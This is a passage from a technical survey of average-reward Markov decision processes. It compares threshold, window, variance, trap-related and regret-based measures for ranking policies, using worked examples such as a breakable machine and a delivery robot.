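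Requiring every reward from some time on to be at least *c* is equivalent to requiring a lower limit of at least *c* only if there are finitely many reward levels. For example, rewards of 0.5 − 1/*n* at step *n* have a lower limit of 0.5 but never reach 0.5. For MDPs with infinitely many states, *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* therefore translates a threshold on the lower limit into an infinite list of "eventually always" conditions. In this example, each condition would allow a smaller shortfall from 0.5 than the one before.

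The same procedure works for the every-window requirement if the MDP's states also record the last *W* − 1 rewards, but the number of states can then grow exponentially with *W*. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues study a related requirement in which window averages must stay between two bounds from the start of the run. They show that checking it is NP-hard even on graphs without random transitions, and that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of overlapping windows.

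For the two average requirements, we keep all the actions, find the maximal end components and calculate the best average in each. The best score is the highest probability of reaching a component whose best average is at least *c*. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) notes that when there is a single reward, the same policies are optimal for the lower and upper averages, even though the two averages may differ on an individual run.

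The difference matters more to an agent that doesn't know its environment. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, find that the best upper average is much easier to achieve. Their agent repeatedly tests each environment it considers possible. It only has to bring its running average close to the best level infinitely often, and the average may be poor in between.

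### Windows of flexible length

The most studied window requirement in formal verification is window mean payoff ("mean payoff" is another name for the long-run average). It requires that, from some time on, every step begins a window of at most ℓ steps whose average is at least *c*. The window can end as soon as its average is high enough, so this requirement is easier to meet than the every-window requirement with *W* = ℓ. For example, alternating rewards of 0 and 1 meet it with *c* = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, although some of their three-step averages are 1/3. Window mean payoff implies that the lower average is at least *c*, because from that time on we can cut the run into consecutive windows that each average at least *c*.

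Tracking flexible windows also takes less memory. Suppose a window begins at step *i* and first reaches an average of *c* at step *j*. Its average stays below *c* until step *j*, so the remaining rewards up to *j* must average more than *c*. Every window that begins between *i* and *j* has therefore reached the threshold by *j* too. This lets Brihaye and colleagues track only one open window at a time. They add its length and its total reward so far to the state. The requirement then becomes a co-Büchi objective, which is met if, from some time on, no window stays open too long.

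On the fast setting with *c* = 0.5, each broken step falls short of the threshold by 0.5 and each working step exceeds it by 0.5. A breakdown of six steps therefore needs six working steps to offset it, so the average over a window that starts with the breakdown takes at least twelve steps to return to the threshold. With ℓ = 10, the fast setting fails with probability 1, and the same argument applies to any other ℓ. It fails even if ℓ can differ between runs.

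Brihaye and colleagues prove that within an end component, the highest probability of meeting such a requirement is always 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when some part of the component is safe even against an opponent who picks the result of every chance event. Making bad luck unlikely is not enough, because any finite stretch of it that remains possible will recur in an endless run. An opponent would keep the fast machine broken forever, so the agent must eventually stop using the fast setting.

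They also find that the best probability can be computed in polynomial time if ℓ is fixed and not too large relative to the MDP. If each run may have its own ℓ, the problem is as hard as solving mean-payoff games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

Gaba combines a threshold that every possible run must meet with a higher one that the agent must meet with probability 1. These conditions differ because a possible run can have probability zero. Suppose the owner of a broken machine can either wait for a repair and then earn 0.6 per step, or exchange it at any time for an old machine that earns 0.5. The owner wants at least 0.5 in every possible run and 0.6 with probability 1. An owner who never gives up will get the repair with probability 1, but would earn 0 in the possible run where it never comes. If the repair comes with probability 0.4 at each step, an owner who gives up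 after ten steps gets at least 0.5 in every run and 0.6 with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. No policy achieves both aims, but an owner who waits longer before giving up can bring this probability as close to 1 as desired while still getting at least 0.5 in every run.

Gaba proves that window mean payoff also has this gap between achieving both aims and coming arbitrarily close. Deciding whether a suitable policy exists is in the same complexity class as for either threshold alone, but the policy may need more memory.

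### Several thresholds at once

A percentile query asks for a policy that meets several thresholds, each with its own probability. For example, a user might want the long-run average to be at least 0.5 with probability 0.95 and at least 0.7 with probability 0.6. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives algorithms for such queries, including queries about several kinds of reward, such as output and energy saved.

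They show that a policy may have to randomise when there is more than one kind of reward. Suppose the agent chooses once and forever between full output with no energy savings and full energy savings with no output. If the query requires each reward to be at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, the agent has to choose by tossing a fair coin.

For thresholds on long-run behaviour, the algorithms replace each maximal end component with a single absorbing state and then look for a policy that reaches these states with suitable probabilities. Upper averages are easy to handle because the agent can pursue each kind of reward in turn. If it alternates between two products, with each block ten times as long as the last, each product has an upper average of 10/11 of its maximum, although the two running averages are never both that high at the same time. Randour and colleagues give a polynomial-time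 algorithm for upper averages. Their algorithm for lower averages takes time exponential in the size of the query but polynomial in the size of the MDP.

### Trading average reward for stability

Another approach limits how much rewards vary and needs no threshold on the reward itself. *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) describes a video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. The stream averages 2 megabits per second in every run, but the viewer may still see stuttering.

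They define three kinds of variance:

- **Global variance** is the variance of the long-run average across runs.
- **Local variance** is the long-run average of the squared difference between each reward and that run's own average.
- **Hybrid variance** replaces the run's own average with the expected average over all runs.

The video stream has a global variance of 0 and a local variance of 8. The table gives the values for some policies on the machine, which starts out working except in the scrapyard case.

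| Policy | Expected average | Global | Expected local | Expected hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always fast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Broken at the start, with scrapyard, then slow | 0.48 | 0.0576 | 0 | 0.0576 |
| One coin toss at the start between always fast and always slow | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fast with probability 4/9 at each working step, otherwise slow | 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

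In each row, the hybrid variance is the sum of the other two. The scrapyard case has no local variance because each run settles at a constant reward, but that reward varies widely between runs, so the owner still faces a large risk.

The last two policies have the same expected average. The single coin toss has less local variance because it moves some of the variation from within runs to between them. It requires the agent to randomise and remember the result. In their 2013 paper, Brázdil and colleagues prove that policies for local variance generally need both randomisation and memory, and that three memory states are always enough. They also show that, for each of the three kinds of variance, the best average attainable with zero variance can be found in polynomial time. On the working machine, the best average with zero local variance is 0.6.

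Low variance doesn't guarantee a minimum reward, since a machine that always earns 0 has no variance. A variance limit also penalises unusually high rewards. A run with zero local variance can still fail infinitely often if the failures become rare enough. For example, a run that earns 0.6 except for a reward of 0 on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a local variance of 0 but fails the every-reward requirement. In their 2016 paper, Brázdil and colleagues call a limit on variance a "soft" constraint, which keeps bad events from happening too often, and contrast it with "hard" constraints that rule them out. They also show that meeting a variance limit may require an agent to alternate between two very different modes of behaviour, staying in each for longer and longer.

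### When a threshold is the right measure

A threshold suits a user who needs a minimum level of performance. For example, running a hospital ventilator at double power by day does not make up for a failure at night. The score also describes a single run better than an expected reward does, because the owner of one machine can act on an 80% chance of a steady income.

Small changes in the threshold can have large effects. At *c* = 0.6, the slow setting scores 1 on every requirement. At *c* = 0.61, every policy scores 0 on the every-reward and every-window requirements, because an agent that keeps using the fast setting keeps breaking down, and one that stops using it ends up with 0.6, which is below the threshold. Unless the task itself supplies the threshold, as it does for a ventilator, the choice between 0.6 and 0.61 is arbitrary. Chatterjee and Henzinger's expected lower limit avoids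 this choice by giving 0.6 to the slow setting and 0 to the fast one. A percentile query reduces the effect by spreading it over several thresholds.

The score also gives no credit for reward above the threshold, so a machine that earns 1 forever ties with one that earns 0.5 forever. In the coin-toss game, all stakes strictly between zero and one half tie under a threshold on wealth, because with any of these stakes, wealth eventually stays above any fixed level with probability 1.

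One remedy is to require the threshold first and then maximise the average. In their 2016 paper, Brázdil and colleagues build a filter that uses the history to block exactly the moves that would make a window constraint impossible to guarantee. Any method for maximising the average can then choose among the remaining moves. With a threshold of 0.5 on the machine, the best average is 0.6, so guaranteeing the threshold lowers the average by 0.2 per step compared with the fast setting.

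None of the four requirements limits how long the agent may take to start meeting it. An agent that earns nothing for a trillion steps and 0.6 per step afterwards scores 1 at *c* = 0.5. Applying the requirement from the first step rules out such delays, but the every-reward version then fails any agent that starts with a broken machine, however quickly the repair comes. It can also make the calculation harder. Brihaye and colleagues show that for window mean payoff with a fixed ℓ, finding the best probability becomes PSPACE-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely. Setting a deadline for meeting the requirement is less strict. The broken machine without the scrapyard has about a 99.4% chance of working again within ten steps, so an owner can require rewards of at least 0.5 from then on with a probability of 0.99.

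The most serious weakness of the every-reward and every-window requirements is that they do not reflect how rare failures are. If the chance of a breakdown on the fast setting fell from 0.1 to one in a billion, the average would be almost 1, but the score would still be 0. The long-run fraction of windows below the threshold, with *W* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, would fall from about 7% to about one in two billion.

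## Traps and guaranteed reward in a known environment

A breakdown can ruin the machine's threshold score, but it does little harm to the average unless the machine has to be scrapped, which lowers the average permanently. When an environment contains states that the agent cannot leave, a policy's long-run average depends mainly on where its runs end up. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can calculate this before it acts.

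### Averaging over recurrent classes

Suppose a stationary policy on a finite MDP has recurrent classes *C*₁, …, *C*ₘ. Let *q*ₖ(*s*) be the probability that a run from state *s* ends up in *C*ₖ, and let *g*ₖ be the average reward inside *C*ₖ. The gain is then

*g*(*s*) = *q*₁(*s*)*g*₁ + … + *q*ₘ(*s*)*g*ₘ.

With probability 1, a run visits each transient state only finitely often and so enters one of the classes after finitely many steps. The rewards collected before then have a finite sum, so they don't affect the limit of the average. If the run enters *C*ₖ, its average reward converges to *g*ₖ by the strong law of large numbers for Markov chains. The long-run average of a run is therefore a random variable that equals *g*ₖ with probability *q*ₖ(*s*). Because rewards are bounded, the limit of the expected averages equals the expectation of this random variable, which is the sum above.

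Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, describe the gain as an "absorption-weighted average of recurrent-class rewards". They note that, as a consequence, it makes no difference for a stationary policy whether we use the lower or upper limit, or whether we take the expectation before or after the limit.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) gives the standard way to calculate the probabilities. Let *T* be the matrix of transition probabilities among the transient states. The matrix (*I* − *T*)⁻¹ = *I* + *T* + *T*² + … contains the expected number of visits to each transient state. Multiplying each number by the probability of stepping from that state into *C*ₖ and adding the results gives *q*ₖ.

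In the broken-machine example with the scrapyard, if the machine is run slow whenever it works, the broken state is the only transient one. The machine stays there with probability 0.5 at each step, so it spends 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 steps there on average. Multiplying this by the per-step chances of repair and scrapping gives the probabilities that the machine is eventually repaired, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or scrapped, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. These probabilities give the same gain of 0.48 as before, although no single run has that long-run average reward.

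The same thing happens whenever a policy may end up in either a good class or a bad one, since the expectation then lies strictly between the two averages. Reporting the distribution of averages is more informative. This distribution lists each possible average with its probability, and has at most one entry per recurrent class. The three policies below have the same gain but very different distributions.

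| Policy | Averages of its runs | Expected average | Chance of at least 0.5 | Chance of at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 or 0, each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.45 with probability 0.9, 0.95 with probability 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |

We can use the list to calculate the gain and any threshold score on the average, but it doesn't always show which policy is better. For example, policy B scores higher than policy C at a threshold of 0.5 but lower at 0.4. One policy is at least as good as another for every user who wants a high average only if it is at least as likely to reach each level. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much risk the user will accept.

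### A trap that the agent can avoid

Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot example shows how averaging over the wrong quantity can mislead. The robot earns 90 points in 10 steps on a direct route through a crowd, with a 1% risk of being destroyed on each trip, or 80 points in 20 steps on a safe route. If it earns nothing on the trip that destroys it, it averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip on the direct route.

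That figure describes a trip by an intact robot and does not account for the fact that the direct route eventually disables the robot. The direct route therefore has a long-run average of 0 points per step, against 4 for the safe route. On the direct route, the robot completes an average of 99 deliveries and earns an average of 8,910 points in its lifetime. On the safe route, it passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning points.

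The direct route has the higher expected total for roughly the first 1,900 steps, because an intact robot earns 9 points per step on it, more than twice as much as on the safe route. An owner who plans to retire the robot on a fixed date should use the safe route until about 800 steps before that date and the direct route after that. In 20 steps, two direct trips earn 177.3 points on average, 97.3 more than one safe trip, but they carry a 1.99% chance of losing all later earnings. The risk is worth taking once the expected remaining earnings fall below 97.3/0.0199, or about 4,890 points, which is what 79 direct trips (about 800 steps) would earn on average.

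Discounting gives the same kind of preference for the near future. Suppose the points arrive at the end of each trip, and write *x* for γ¹⁰, the discount over ten steps. The discounted values of the two routes are

direct: 89.1*x*/(1 − 0.99*x*), and safe: 80*x*²/(1 − *x*²).

Setting the two routes' values equal gives 9.9*x*² + 80*x* − 89.1 = 0, so *x* ≈ 0.9920 and γ ≈ 0.9992. The direct route has the higher value when γ is below this threshold, and the safe route has the higher value when γ is above it.

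| Discount factor per step | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 359 |
| 0.999 | 4,443 | 3,958 |
| 0.9999 | 8,100 | 39,958 |

Even a discount factor of 0.999 leads the robot into the crowd. The result also depends on what the designer counts as a step. If a whole trip is one step, the preferred route changes at γ = 9.1/9.9 ≈ 0.919, so a factor of 0.99 selects the safe route. The long-run averages rank the routes the same way with either unit, because the direct route averages 0 both per step and per trip.

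The average also has a weakness, because it falls to 0 with any risk of destruction per trip, however small. With no risk, the direct route would earn 9 points per step forever. With a risk of one in a billion per trip, its average is 0, even though the robot would earn about 90 billion points before being destroyed. The safe route would need more than 22 billion steps to earn as much. The average still identifies the better route for an endless task, but no real robot will work for that long.

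### A trap that every policy enters

If no policy can avoid the trap and the reward inside is always 0, every policy has a gain of 0 and scores 0 on any positive threshold. A useful measure must then cover the time before the agent enters the trap.

Suppose an agent has two policies. The careful policy earns 1 per step and has a 0.01 probability of entering the trap at each step. The bold policy earns 1.5 per step, but its probability of entering the trap is 0.02 per step.

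| | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 0 | 0 |
| Expected steps before the trap | 100 | 50 |
| Expected total reward | 100 | 75 |
| Median total reward | 69 | 52.5 |
| Average reward while still free | 1 | 1.5 |

The number of steps before the trap has a geometric distribution, so its mean is one divided by the risk per step. Multiplying this mean by the reward per step gives the expected total reward. The careful policy earns less per step than the bold policy does before reaching the trap, but it lasts longer and earns more in total.

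The totals and survival times are averages, so either policy can do better in a single pair of runs. If two agents follow the policies independently, the careful one collects more with a probability of about 57%. The bold policy has the higher expected total over any fixed period of up to 109 steps. It also ranks first by discounted sum when γ is below 1/1.01, or about 0.990.

The trap acts much like a discount factor because, as Dai notes, a constant chance of termination has the same effect in expectation. The two policies carry different risks, so their discount factors differ. The careful policy's expected total is the discounted sum of a constant reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, and the bold policy's is the discounted sum of 1.5 at γ = 0.98. A designer who leaves the trap out of the model and discounts both policies at the same rate will choose the bold one, whatever the rate.

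When every gain is 0 in this way, the expected total reward equals the bias, so ranking policies by expected total reward is the same as using bias optimality. If the trap gives a constant reward other than 0, we can first subtract it from the reward at every step.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* gives two conditions under which we can maximise total reward directly. At least one policy must end the process with probability 1 from every state, and every stationary policy that might not end it must have a total reward of minus infinity from some state. The best total reward is then finite and is the only solution of a single Bellman equation, which sets each state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and expected next value. Both conditions hold when a trap is unavoidable, because every policy then ends the process.

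Another example in the paper shows what can go wrong without them. An agent can stay in a state forever with a reward of 0, or leave for another state where the reward is also 0 forever. Leaving gives a one-off reward of +1 in one version of the example and −1 in the other. Staying and leaving have the same gain in both versions, although leaving is better in the first and worse in the second. In the second version, the Bellman equation for the starting state is *V* = max(*V*, −1). Every number from −1 upwards solves it, so the equation does not identify the true best total of 0.

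### Average reward before the trap

In the careful and bold example, the agent has only one state before the trap, so its average reward while outside the trap is the reward in that state. With several such states, we need to know how often the agent is in each, given that it has not yet entered the trap, to calculate the average.

A quasi-stationary distribution gives these frequencies. If an agent starts from this distribution and has not entered the trap by some later step, its state at that step still has the same distribution. *Representation and Characterization of Quasistationary Distributions for Markov Chains* (2024) traces the idea to Wright's discussion of gene frequencies in 1931 and the name to Bartlett.

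*Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) gives the calculation for a finite chain. Take the matrix *T* of transition probabilities among the states outside the trap, and assume that the chain can get from any of these states to any other without entering the trap. The quasi-stationary distribution ν is the unique set of positive weights that add up to 1 and satisfy

ν*T* = λν,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *T*. From this start, the agent survives each step with probability λ, so its survival time is geometric.

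For the machine with the scrapyard on the fast setting, λ is about 0.983. The quasi-stationary distribution puts a weight of 0.828 on working and 0.172 on broken. The risk per step is 0.1 × 0.172 ≈ 0.017, and the average reward is 0.828.

This average is higher than the 0.8 that the same setting earns without the scrapyard, so by this measure a chance of being scrapped improves the machine. The average rises because long breakdowns often end in the scrapyard, so the survivors tend to be machines with short breakdowns. Dickman and Vidigal warn in *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state* that a quasi-stationary distribution is not truly stationary, since probability keeps flowing irreversibly into the absorbing state.

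Ranking policies by their quasi-stationary averages can even put a policy that earns less in total first. In the version where the slow setting wears the machine out with probability 0.001 per step, "always slow" has a quasi-stationary average of 0.6 and earns 600 in total from a working start. "Always fast" has a higher average, 0.828, but earns 50 in total, a twelfth as much.

The average becomes useful once we combine it with the risk. From a quasi-stationary start,

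expected total = average while free/risk per step.

For the fast machine with the scrapyard this gives 0.828/0.0172 ≈ 48.3, and for the careful and bold policies it again gives 100 and 75. The average alone ranks the policies correctly if they all face the same risk, but the risk generally depends on the policy. *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions* (2016), which studies a controlled population that eventually dies out, therefore assigns each control its own distribution and absorption rate.

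*Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) distinguishes the present state of a process that has survived so far from its state at an earlier moment, given that it survived long afterwards. A fast machine that has survived for a long time is working now with probability 0.828. At a typical moment in its past, it was working with probability 0.854, because a machine that was working then was more likely to last until now. An owner who averages the full records of very old machines will therefore get about 0.854 rather than 0.828.

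### Guaranteed reward

A guaranteed-reward region poses the opposite problem to a trap. Suppose the region gives a reward of 2 per step whatever the agent does, and two policies are certain to enter it eventually. Outside the region, the late policy receives 1 per step and enters with probability 0.01 at each step, while the early policy receives 0.5 per step and enters with probability 0.02.

Both policies have a gain of 2 and score 1 on every threshold up to 2. These are the maximum values, so these measures can't distinguish the policies. Before entry, the late policy earns 1 less than 2 per step for 100 steps on average, a total shortfall of 100. The early policy earns 1.5 less per step for an average of 50 steps, a total of 75. These are the numbers from the trap example with the sign reversed. The early policy is better in the long run, although the late one has the higher expected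 total reward over the first 109 steps and the higher expected discounted reward under any discount factor below about 0.990.

The delay before entry is easier to understand than the shortfall, but ranking policies by delay can give a different order. If the late policy earned 1.4 outside, its shortfall would be only 0.6 × 100 = 60. That would be smaller than the early policy's shortfall, even though the late policy takes twice as long to enter.

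A policy with the best gain can still have an arbitrarily large shortfall. In an example from the multichain paper, an agent must return to a particular state before it can leave for a region where it receives a reward of 1 per step. The short way back takes one step and gives a reward of −*K*, while the long way takes two steps and gives a total reward of 2. Both ways lead to a gain of 1. The paper gives the advantage of the long way as *K* + 2, which counts only the rewards before entry. Since the long way also delays entry by one step, and so forgoes a reward of 1, its total reward is *K* + 1 higher at any time after both ways have reached the region.

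When entry is uncertain, average reward can distinguish between policies again. If the region pays 1 and an agent that misses it falls into a trap that pays 0, the gain equals the probability of entry. In one of Wang and Atia's test models, a safe action leads to the region with probability 0.4, while a risky action has an estimated probability of 0.5 but a true value that may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. The risky action has the higher estimate, but an agent that maximises its worst-case gain should choose the safe one, because the risky action's probability could be as low as 0.1.

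If the agent can also stay outside both regions forever, it must choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. A guaranteed 0.45 per step has a lower gain than a 50% chance of entering the rewarding region, even though half of the agents that take the gamble end up with nothing. The distribution of averages is again more informative here than the gain.

The gain also doesn't measure how long the agent takes to reach the guaranteed reward. Wang and Atia describe a state with reward 0 from which the agent moves, with probability ε per step, to an absorbing state with reward 1. The gain is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is 0. When ε is one in a billion, the gain is still 1, although the agent takes an expected billion steps to enter the absorbing state. If the agent never enters in some runs, the expected delay over all runs is infinite, so a report should give the probability of entry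 and the expected delay among runs in which the agent enters.

### Finding the policy with the best average

In an MDP with traps, the best attainable average can depend on the starting state. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) notes that such problems need more than one optimality equation. The first equation requires the agent to preserve its long-run prospects:

*g*\*(*s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *g*\*(*s*′),

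where *g*\*(*s*) is the best gain from state *s*. On the machine with the scrapyard and a harmless slow setting, *g*\* is 0.6 from working and 0.48 from broken. The slow setting keeps the expected future gain at 0.6. The fast setting lowers it to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.588. It earns 0.4 more on the next step, but no finite reward can make up for a permanent loss of 0.012 per step. The first equation therefore rules the fast setting out. A second equation compares immediate rewards and biases among the actions that remain.

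*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* gives a learning algorithm that divides the problem in a similar way. The algorithm first finds the groups of states where the agent can stay forever, which play the same role as the maximal end components of formal verification. Within each group, it learns the best average reward the agent can get by staying. It then treats the choice between groups as a stopping problem, in which the agent earns a reward equal to a group's average for stopping there and 0 for every other move.

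For the machine, the stopping reward is 0.6 in the working state and 0 in the scrapyard. The agent cannot stay in the broken state, whose value in the stopping problem is again 0.48. The expected stopping reward is the best gain from the agent's starting state, as the decomposition over recurrent classes implies.

With probability 1, the algorithm's estimates converge to the best gains, and after some finite time it produces only policies that attain them. It must be given the set of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. The data may have to come from several runs or a simulator, because a single run can get stuck before visiting every part of the MDP.

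Lee and Ryu extend policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by making small changes to its action probabilities. Their formula for the direction of improvement has two parts. The first part covers recurrent states and weights each action's relative value by the fraction of time the agent spends in the state. The second part covers transient states and weights the long-run average that follows each action by the expected number of visits to the state. The second part is always 0 in unichain MDPs, where a choice at a transient state does not affect the average.

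The method considers only policies that give every action a positive probability, because the gain can jump when a probability reaches 0. This is a serious limitation when a trap is avoidable. Any policy that uses the fast setting with positive probability eventually sends the machine to the scrapyard, so every policy the method considers has a gain of 0, while "always slow" has a gain of 0.6. Lee and Ryu's guarantee is relative to the best policy of this restricted kind, so it has no value here. The robot has the same problem if it takes the direct route on even one trip in a million.

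Wang and Atia consider an agent that knows only a range for each transition probability and wants the best worst-case gain. They adapt the two equations by comparing worst-case gains before rewards and biases. In each of three small test models, their planner found a policy with the best worst-case gain. A planner that relied on the estimated probabilities chose policies whose worst-case gains were lower by 2, 0.925 and 0.3.

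### Where each measure still ranks policies

The table assumes that the reward is constant inside each trap and region, and positive outside the traps. In the last column, a policy may never reach the region.

| Measure | Avoidable trap | Unavoidable trap | Certain entry to guaranteed reward | Uncertain entry to guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected long-run average | Yes. Robot: safe 4, direct 0 | No, all tie | No, all tie | Yes, largely by probability of entry |
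| Distribution of averages | Yes | No, all tie | No, all tie | Shows the risks, but may not give a single order |
| Probability of meeting a threshold | Yes, if the threshold lies between the two levels | No, all tie | No, all tie | Yes, by probability of entry if only the region meets the threshold |
| Expected total before the trap, or shortfall before entry | Only separates policies that avoid the trap from those that do not | Yes. Careful 100, bold 75 | Yes. Late 100, early 75 (lower is better) | No, infinite for every policy that may miss the region |
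| Expected time before the trap or entry | Only separates policies that avoid the trap from those that do not | Yes, but leaves out reward | Yes, but leaves out reward | Only among runs that enter |
| Average reward while outside | Misleading. Robot: direct 9, safe 4 | Leaves out risk. Careful 1, bold 1.5 | Leaves out the reward to come | Leaves out the chance of entry |
| Discounted sum | Yes, but the robot's order changes at γ ≈ 0.9992 | Yes, but the order changes at γ ≈ 0.990 | Yes, but the order changes at γ ≈ 0.990 | Yes, but the order may depend on γ |

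## Regret and recoverability in an unknown environment

The delivery robot's owner could compare the two routes because they knew the risk of destruction was 1%. An agent without such knowledge has to learn by acting, and some of the actions it tries will turn out badly. Regret measures how much reward it loses while learning.

### Regret against the best policy

Regret is the reward a comparator would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. The usual comparator knows the environment and follows the best policy from the first step. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, define regret after *T* steps as

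Regret(*T*) = *Tg*\* − (total reward in the first *T* steps),

where *g*\* is the best gain from the starting state.

Dividing regret by *T* gives the best gain *g*\* minus the agent's running average. The running average therefore converges to *g*\* exactly when Regret(*T*)/*T* goes to 0, meaning that regret is sublinear, or grows more slowly than time. An agent with a regret of 10√*T* has lost an average of 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 per step after a million. An agent that always runs the two-state machine on the slow setting has a regret of about 0.2*T*, so its running average stays about 0.2 below *g*\*.

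Unlike the long-run average, regret permanently includes early losses, such as 10,000 wasted steps at the start.

The definition above mixes mistakes with bad luck, because a breakdown on the fast setting raises regret even though fast is the right choice. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, remove the luck by giving each action a fixed penalty. The penalty is how far the action falls short of the best one in immediate reward plus expected bias of the next state. On the machine, the penalty is 0 for each fast step and 0.2 for each slow step. The expected regret under the two definitions differs by at most the span of the optimal bias, which is 2 here.

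An agent with low total regret can still play badly for long spells. Many learning algorithms work in episodes, following one policy until the number of times they have tried some action in some state has doubled, and then choosing a new policy. Doubling takes longer as the counts grow, so a late experiment with a bad policy lasts longer. Suppose an agent normally runs the machine fast but, for each *k*, switches to slow for 2ᵏ steps starting at step 4ᵏ. It takes at most about 2√*T* slow steps in *T* steps, so its regret is sublinear, but the spell that starts at step 1,048,576 lasts 1,024 steps. Boone and Gaujal prove that the doubling rule generally causes this problem. They propose another rule for ending episodes, under which the expected regret over the *T* steps from the start of a late experiment grows only logarithmically with *T*. Their proof covers MDPs in which every policy visits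 every state, and communicating MDPs if the agent knows which transitions are possible.

### Heaven or hell

No learning algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. The heaven-or-hell problem from the first section shows why. In Osband and Van Roy's version, heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and hell gives 0, and each of the two actions is equally likely to be the one that leads to heaven.

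To keep the arithmetic simple, let the first reward arrive with the first action. Let *q* be the probability that the agent picks the first action. It has no evidence when it chooses, so *q* is the same in both cases. It reaches heaven with probability *q* if heaven lies behind the first action and 1 − *q* if it lies behind the second. The overall probability is

½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½.

Nothing the agent does later changes its reward, so its expected total is *T*/2. The comparator collects *T*, which gives every agent an expected regret of exactly *T*/2. Since this is the average over the two cases, every agent has a regret of at least *T*/2 in one of them.

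Some prior evidence reduces the expected regret but does not make it sublinear. If the first action leads to heaven with probability 0.99, the best agent picks it and still has an expected regret of 0.01*T*.

With equal probabilities, regret can't rank agents. An agent that thinks carefully has the same expected regret as one that tosses a coin, and in a single run each has a regret of either 0 or *T*. The comparator does better only because it has information the agent could not have obtained.

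### From resets to weakly communicating MDPs

Guarantees of sublinear regret therefore need an assumption that limits how much reward a mistake can lose. The strictest such assumption is that the environment returns to a starting state every *L* steps, as a game does. In heaven-or-hell with resets, the agent knows the right action after one episode, so its expected regret is *L*/2 no matter how long it runs.

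Posterior sampling is a learning method suited to such tasks. The agent begins with a probability for each possible MDP. In each episode, it first draws one MDP at random according to its current probabilities, then follows the best policy for that MDP, and finally updates the probabilities.

Without resets, the agent has to decide when an episode ends, which makes regret harder to analyse. Osband and Van Roy give an example with one state and one action, where the reward is always 1 or always 0 with equal probability. An episode ends at the first reward or after 1,000 steps. A wrong draw from the posterior therefore lasts one step if the true reward is 1, but 1,000 steps if it is 0. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel, and over 1,000 steps the expected discrepancy is about 250. An earlier proof for posterior sampling without resets relied on them cancelling, though Osband and Van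 Roy say that its conclusion may still be true.

In a communicating MDP, the agent can recover from any mistake by returning to the state it left, so the reward it loses depends on how long the return takes. The diameter *D* is the expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy, for the pair of states where that time is longest. In the machine example, getting from working to broken takes 10 steps on average and getting back takes 2.5, so *D* is 10.

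The best-known algorithm for this class, UCRL2, is optimistic. It keeps a set of MDPs that are consistent with its data and follows the policy with the highest gain in the most favourable of them. If that MDP is close to the truth, the agent does well. Otherwise the new data eventually rule the MDP out. With high probability, its regret is at most proportional to

*DS*√(*AT*),

up to logarithmic factors, where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions.

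The constants matter in practice. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) quotes a version of the bound with a constant of 34. For the two-state machine, that bound falls below *T*, the most an agent could lose, only after about 33 million steps. A real agent would probably learn the better of two settings much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

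In a weakly communicating MDP, the diameter can be infinite because the agent may be unable to return to some states. Bartlett and Tewari replace it with *H*, the span of the optimal bias. Their algorithm, REGAL, also considers the MDPs that fit its data, but maximises the gain minus a multiple of the span. This makes it less likely to pursue a high gain that it could reach only by giving up a lot of reward. The bound becomes *HS*√(*AT*), again up to logarithmic factors.

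They also define a one-way diameter, the shortest expected time to reach the state with the highest bias from the state furthest from it. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most the one-way diameter, which is at most *D*. The table compares the machine with their two-state example from the first section. Here, the example has a reward of 0.9 in the first state and 1 in the second, with a 0.01 chance per step of moving permanently to the second.

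| MDP | Span *H* | One-way diameter | Diameter *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state machine | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| One-way move to a slightly better state | 10 | 100 | Infinite |

In the second MDP, a bound based on the span is still informative, although one based on the diameter is not. Bartlett and Tewari also show that the dependence on √*T* is unavoidable in the worst case. For any algorithm and any sufficiently large *T*, there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least proportional to the one-way diameter times √(*SAT*).

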